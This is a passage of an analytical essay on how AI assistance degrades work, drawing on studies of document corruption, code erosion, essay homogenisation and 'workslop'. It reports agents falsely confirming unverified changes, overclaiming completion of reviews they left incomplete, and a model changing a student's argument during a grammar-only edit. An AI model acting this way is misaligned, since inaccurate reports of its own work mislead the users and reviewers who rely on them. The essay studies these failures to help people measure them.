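If a register of 100 suppliers comes back with 90 entries and a score of 0.75, the loss of 0.25 consists of 0.10 deletion and 0.15 corruption. Across the 38 domains in which counting items made sense, deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, the two weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

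The split closely matches the one between missing and false content. A user who doesn't notice a deleted supplier makes an omission error, and one who accepts a corrupted date makes a commission error. If the pattern holds, the risk will shift from omission errors towards commission errors as models improve.

However, the formula would count all of the loss as corruption if a model dropped ten suppliers and invented ten others, because the count would still be 100. A second analysis, which labelled each failure by type, found less difference between models. Deletion made up 43% of GPT 4o's failures and 28% of Claude 4.6 Opus's. GPT 4o probably deleted a lot of content at a time, which would make deletion a larger share of its loss than of its failures.

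Deletions may be easier to notice in an edited document than in a summary. Laban and colleagues suggest that users will see the document shrink, but will need to review it carefully to detect corruption. The manager might remember that the register had 100 suppliers, but is unlikely to remember all 100 notice periods.

This is still a guess about people, because no human reviewed any of the edits. DELEGATE-52 reports only rates of model faults, and a reviewer might have caught most of the critical failures or none of them. Researchers could test this by asking people to approve successive edits to documents, some of which lose 20% of their content in one step and others 2% in each of ten steps. If people caught the single large loss and missed the small ones, gradual damage would need its own precautions, even if each mistake were an ordinary omission or commission error.

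### Evidence from newer models

GPT 5.4, from March 2026, kept nearly five times as much content as GPT 4o, which is 16 months older. Current models probably do even better. Other tests show that later models can still damage files or hide gaps in their work, but these tests measure different things, so their rates are not comparable with DELEGATE-52's.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests what agents do when a user wrongly tells them that correct work contains a mistake. In one case, a finance worker pastes in a line saying the approved dollar-to-euro rate has moved from 0.92 to 0.88. GPT-5.6-Sol had a second agent change the file, confirmed the change, and told the user that the file now reflected the live rate. It never established that the rate had moved. GPT-5.6-Sol made damaging corrections like this in 35% of runs. The damage comes in one step, and a user who relies on the confirmation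 makes a commission error, even though the user made the false claim.

A model can also make missing work harder to notice by reporting that it has finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents large collections of material to review, such as 100 files of code for a security audit. Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable explicitly overclaimed in their reports in 87 of the 128 cases where they left a review incomplete. Believing such a report is a commission error, like believing a model's false answer that a contract has no renewal clause.

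The best evidence for truly gradual degradation comes from software. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write programs and then extend their own code as the requirements grew. In one five-stage task, the program first searches Python files, then has to handle other languages, and later more complex search patterns. At each stage, the model is given only the new requirements and the existing code.

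Their measure of structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions:

Weight of a function = number of independent paths through it × √(lines of code)

Erosion = weight of functions with more than 10 paths ÷ weight of all functions

For instance, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines weighs 200. If the rest of the program is ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each, they weigh 20 apiece, and the erosion is 200 ÷ 400, or 50%.

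Erosion rose in 77% of runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5%. Telling the agents to write cleaner code improved their initial code but did not slow the decline. Much of the code was also incorrect, because even GPT 5.5, the best performer, passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages.

Even when the code works, each addition can make the next one harder. A programmer who approves a stage may find nothing false or missing in it, and the harm appears only when a later feature takes longer to build. The cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and the end of a problem. DELEGATE-52 would not detect this, because it tests whether a model can restore a document, not whether it can build on one. Its near-perfect results for Python are therefore compatible with the decline that Orlanski and colleagues found.

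Software written by people also decays. Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects and found the agents' code twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. The human projects got worse less often and by smaller amounts. Their maintainers could stop and tidy the code, while the agents went straight from one feature to the next, so the comparison partly reflects how the two groups worked. A programmer may also knowingly accept messy code to meet a deadline. As with emphasis, there is no single correct amount of complexity, and the threshold of 10 paths is a convention. Gradual erosion is a fault that the original two categories describe poorly, but it is often unclear whether the person who accepted the code made an error.

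### Work that is worse than the user's own

Suppose a model's draft of the negotiating brief would score 60 out of 100, and the manager's edits raise it to 70, so the manager sees an improvement. If the manager would have scored 80 working alone, the brief is 10 points worse than it could have been, but there is no 80-point version to compare it with. Checking the brief against the contract would reveal false statements and some gaps, but not this loss. If the manager saved three hours, the lower score could be a reasonable trade-off.

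Researchers therefore need a baseline without AI. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, 45 without AI and 55 with access to GPT-4o mini. About half of those with access used it little or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the group without access. The other half had the model write much of the text.

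These heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the people without AI rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied. They evidently noticed some of the loss and accepted it. The share of essays that took a neutral position was also 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users. But the heavy users chose to rely on the model, and people without strong opinions might be more inclined to do so. Random assignment makes the two original groups comparable, but not the heavy users and the people without AI. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that the essays failed to convey what the writers thought.

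A second experiment in the same paper has a closer baseline, the writers' own revisions. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three models. The models replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students did. On a scale from 0 (the same mix of words) to 1 (no words in common), the students' revisions mostly differed from their drafts by 0.2 to 0.3, while those by Claude Haiku, which changed the least of the three models, differed by an average of 0.48.

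Different vocabulary isn't necessarily worse, but some edits changed the argument. One student had argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku was asked only to correct the grammar, but it wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and still concluded that America was not ready. A student who accepted this edit would have made an ordinary commission error, judged against the original draft.

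Other losses involve no false statement. Marketing professors Jin Ho Yun and Shiri Melumad had people learn about a topic, such as growing vegetables, from either a language model or a web search, and then write advice for a friend. The research included seven experiments with 10,462 participants, according to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). Yun and Melumad argue that people learn less deeply from a model's summary, even when the core facts are the same, because they do less to find and combine the information themselves.

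In one experiment, 1,501 evaluators who didn't know the source rated advice based on the model as less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on web search (infoDOCKET, 2025). The writers were at least partly aware of the loss, since Çelebi (2025) reports in *Study shows AI summaries kill motivation to check sources* that they felt they had learned less. Because the comparison was with web search, the results don't show that the advice was worse than what people would have written without help. They also don't show that anyone made a mistake, since someone may only want a quick answer about vegetables.

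The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion about whether AI makes work worse. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. This finding doesn't show that AI makes people's work worse, because the combination can still do better than the person alone. If a person scores 60 alone, the AI scores 80 and the two together score 70, the combination is 10 points worse than the AI but 10 points better than the person. In that case, letting the AI do the whole task would have been better still.

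### Poor work passed to colleagues

Sometimes the recipient, rather than the user, notices the loss. Researchers at BetterUp Labs and Stanford University's Social Media Lab coined "workslop" for AI-generated work that "masquerades as good work" but does little to advance the task (quoted in Fortune, 2025). BetterUp says they surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025.

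*Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports that 41% of respondents recalled receiving a specific piece of workslop that affected their work. 53% admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low effort or low quality, and one in ten said this of at least half of what they sent. The main reason they gave was being stretched too thin.

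When people know their work is poor, the fault lies in their decision to send it anyway. This is neither an omission nor a commission error, because the AI has not misled them. Better checking would not help if they lack the time to fix what they find. People could send poor work knowingly long before AI, and without a baseline, the survey can't show whether they now send more of it. Two of the three writers work for BetterUp, a coaching company that sells help with the problem.

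The survey counts only the poor work that recipients recognised. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), an interview study, a woman who writes bids for contracts says she can tell when colleagues have pasted in ChatGPT's answer, partly because it doesn't emphasise the right points. She can't know how many such bids she has missed. Some people hide their use of AI. One worker in *The Fabricated Front* (2026) edits AI-written reports to sound more natural and sometimes adds a grammatical error so that colleagues will think a person wrote them.

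A fair comparison would include the recipient's time. Choudhuri and colleagues cite an estimate that workers who receive workslop spend 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. If a manager saves an hour on a brief and a colleague spends two hours repairing it, the manager will record a gain, but the company will have lost an hour overall.

### When the baseline disappears

Regular use of AI can also remove the evidence needed for a comparison. *The Fabricated Front* describes how this happens with software that takes notes in meetings. People skip meetings because they expect to read the notes, so fewer people can tell when the notes are wrong. Even if the notes are no worse than before, an error that five participants would once have caught may go unchallenged when only one attended.

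People's unaided ability can change as well. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research that associates routine, trusting use of AI with a decline in experts' unaided judgement. Suppose the manager could once write an 80-point brief alone but now scores only 70, while briefs written with the model have stayed at 70. Comparing the two today would show no loss, although the company's briefs are 10 points worse than they used to be.

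To measure that loss, the company would need briefs from before it adopted the model, or from people who still wrote without it. It could ask evaluators to score the briefs without telling them which were written with the model, as Yun and Melumad did with advice. The contracts would need to be similarly difficult to negotiate, since a harder negotiation could make a good brief look worse.
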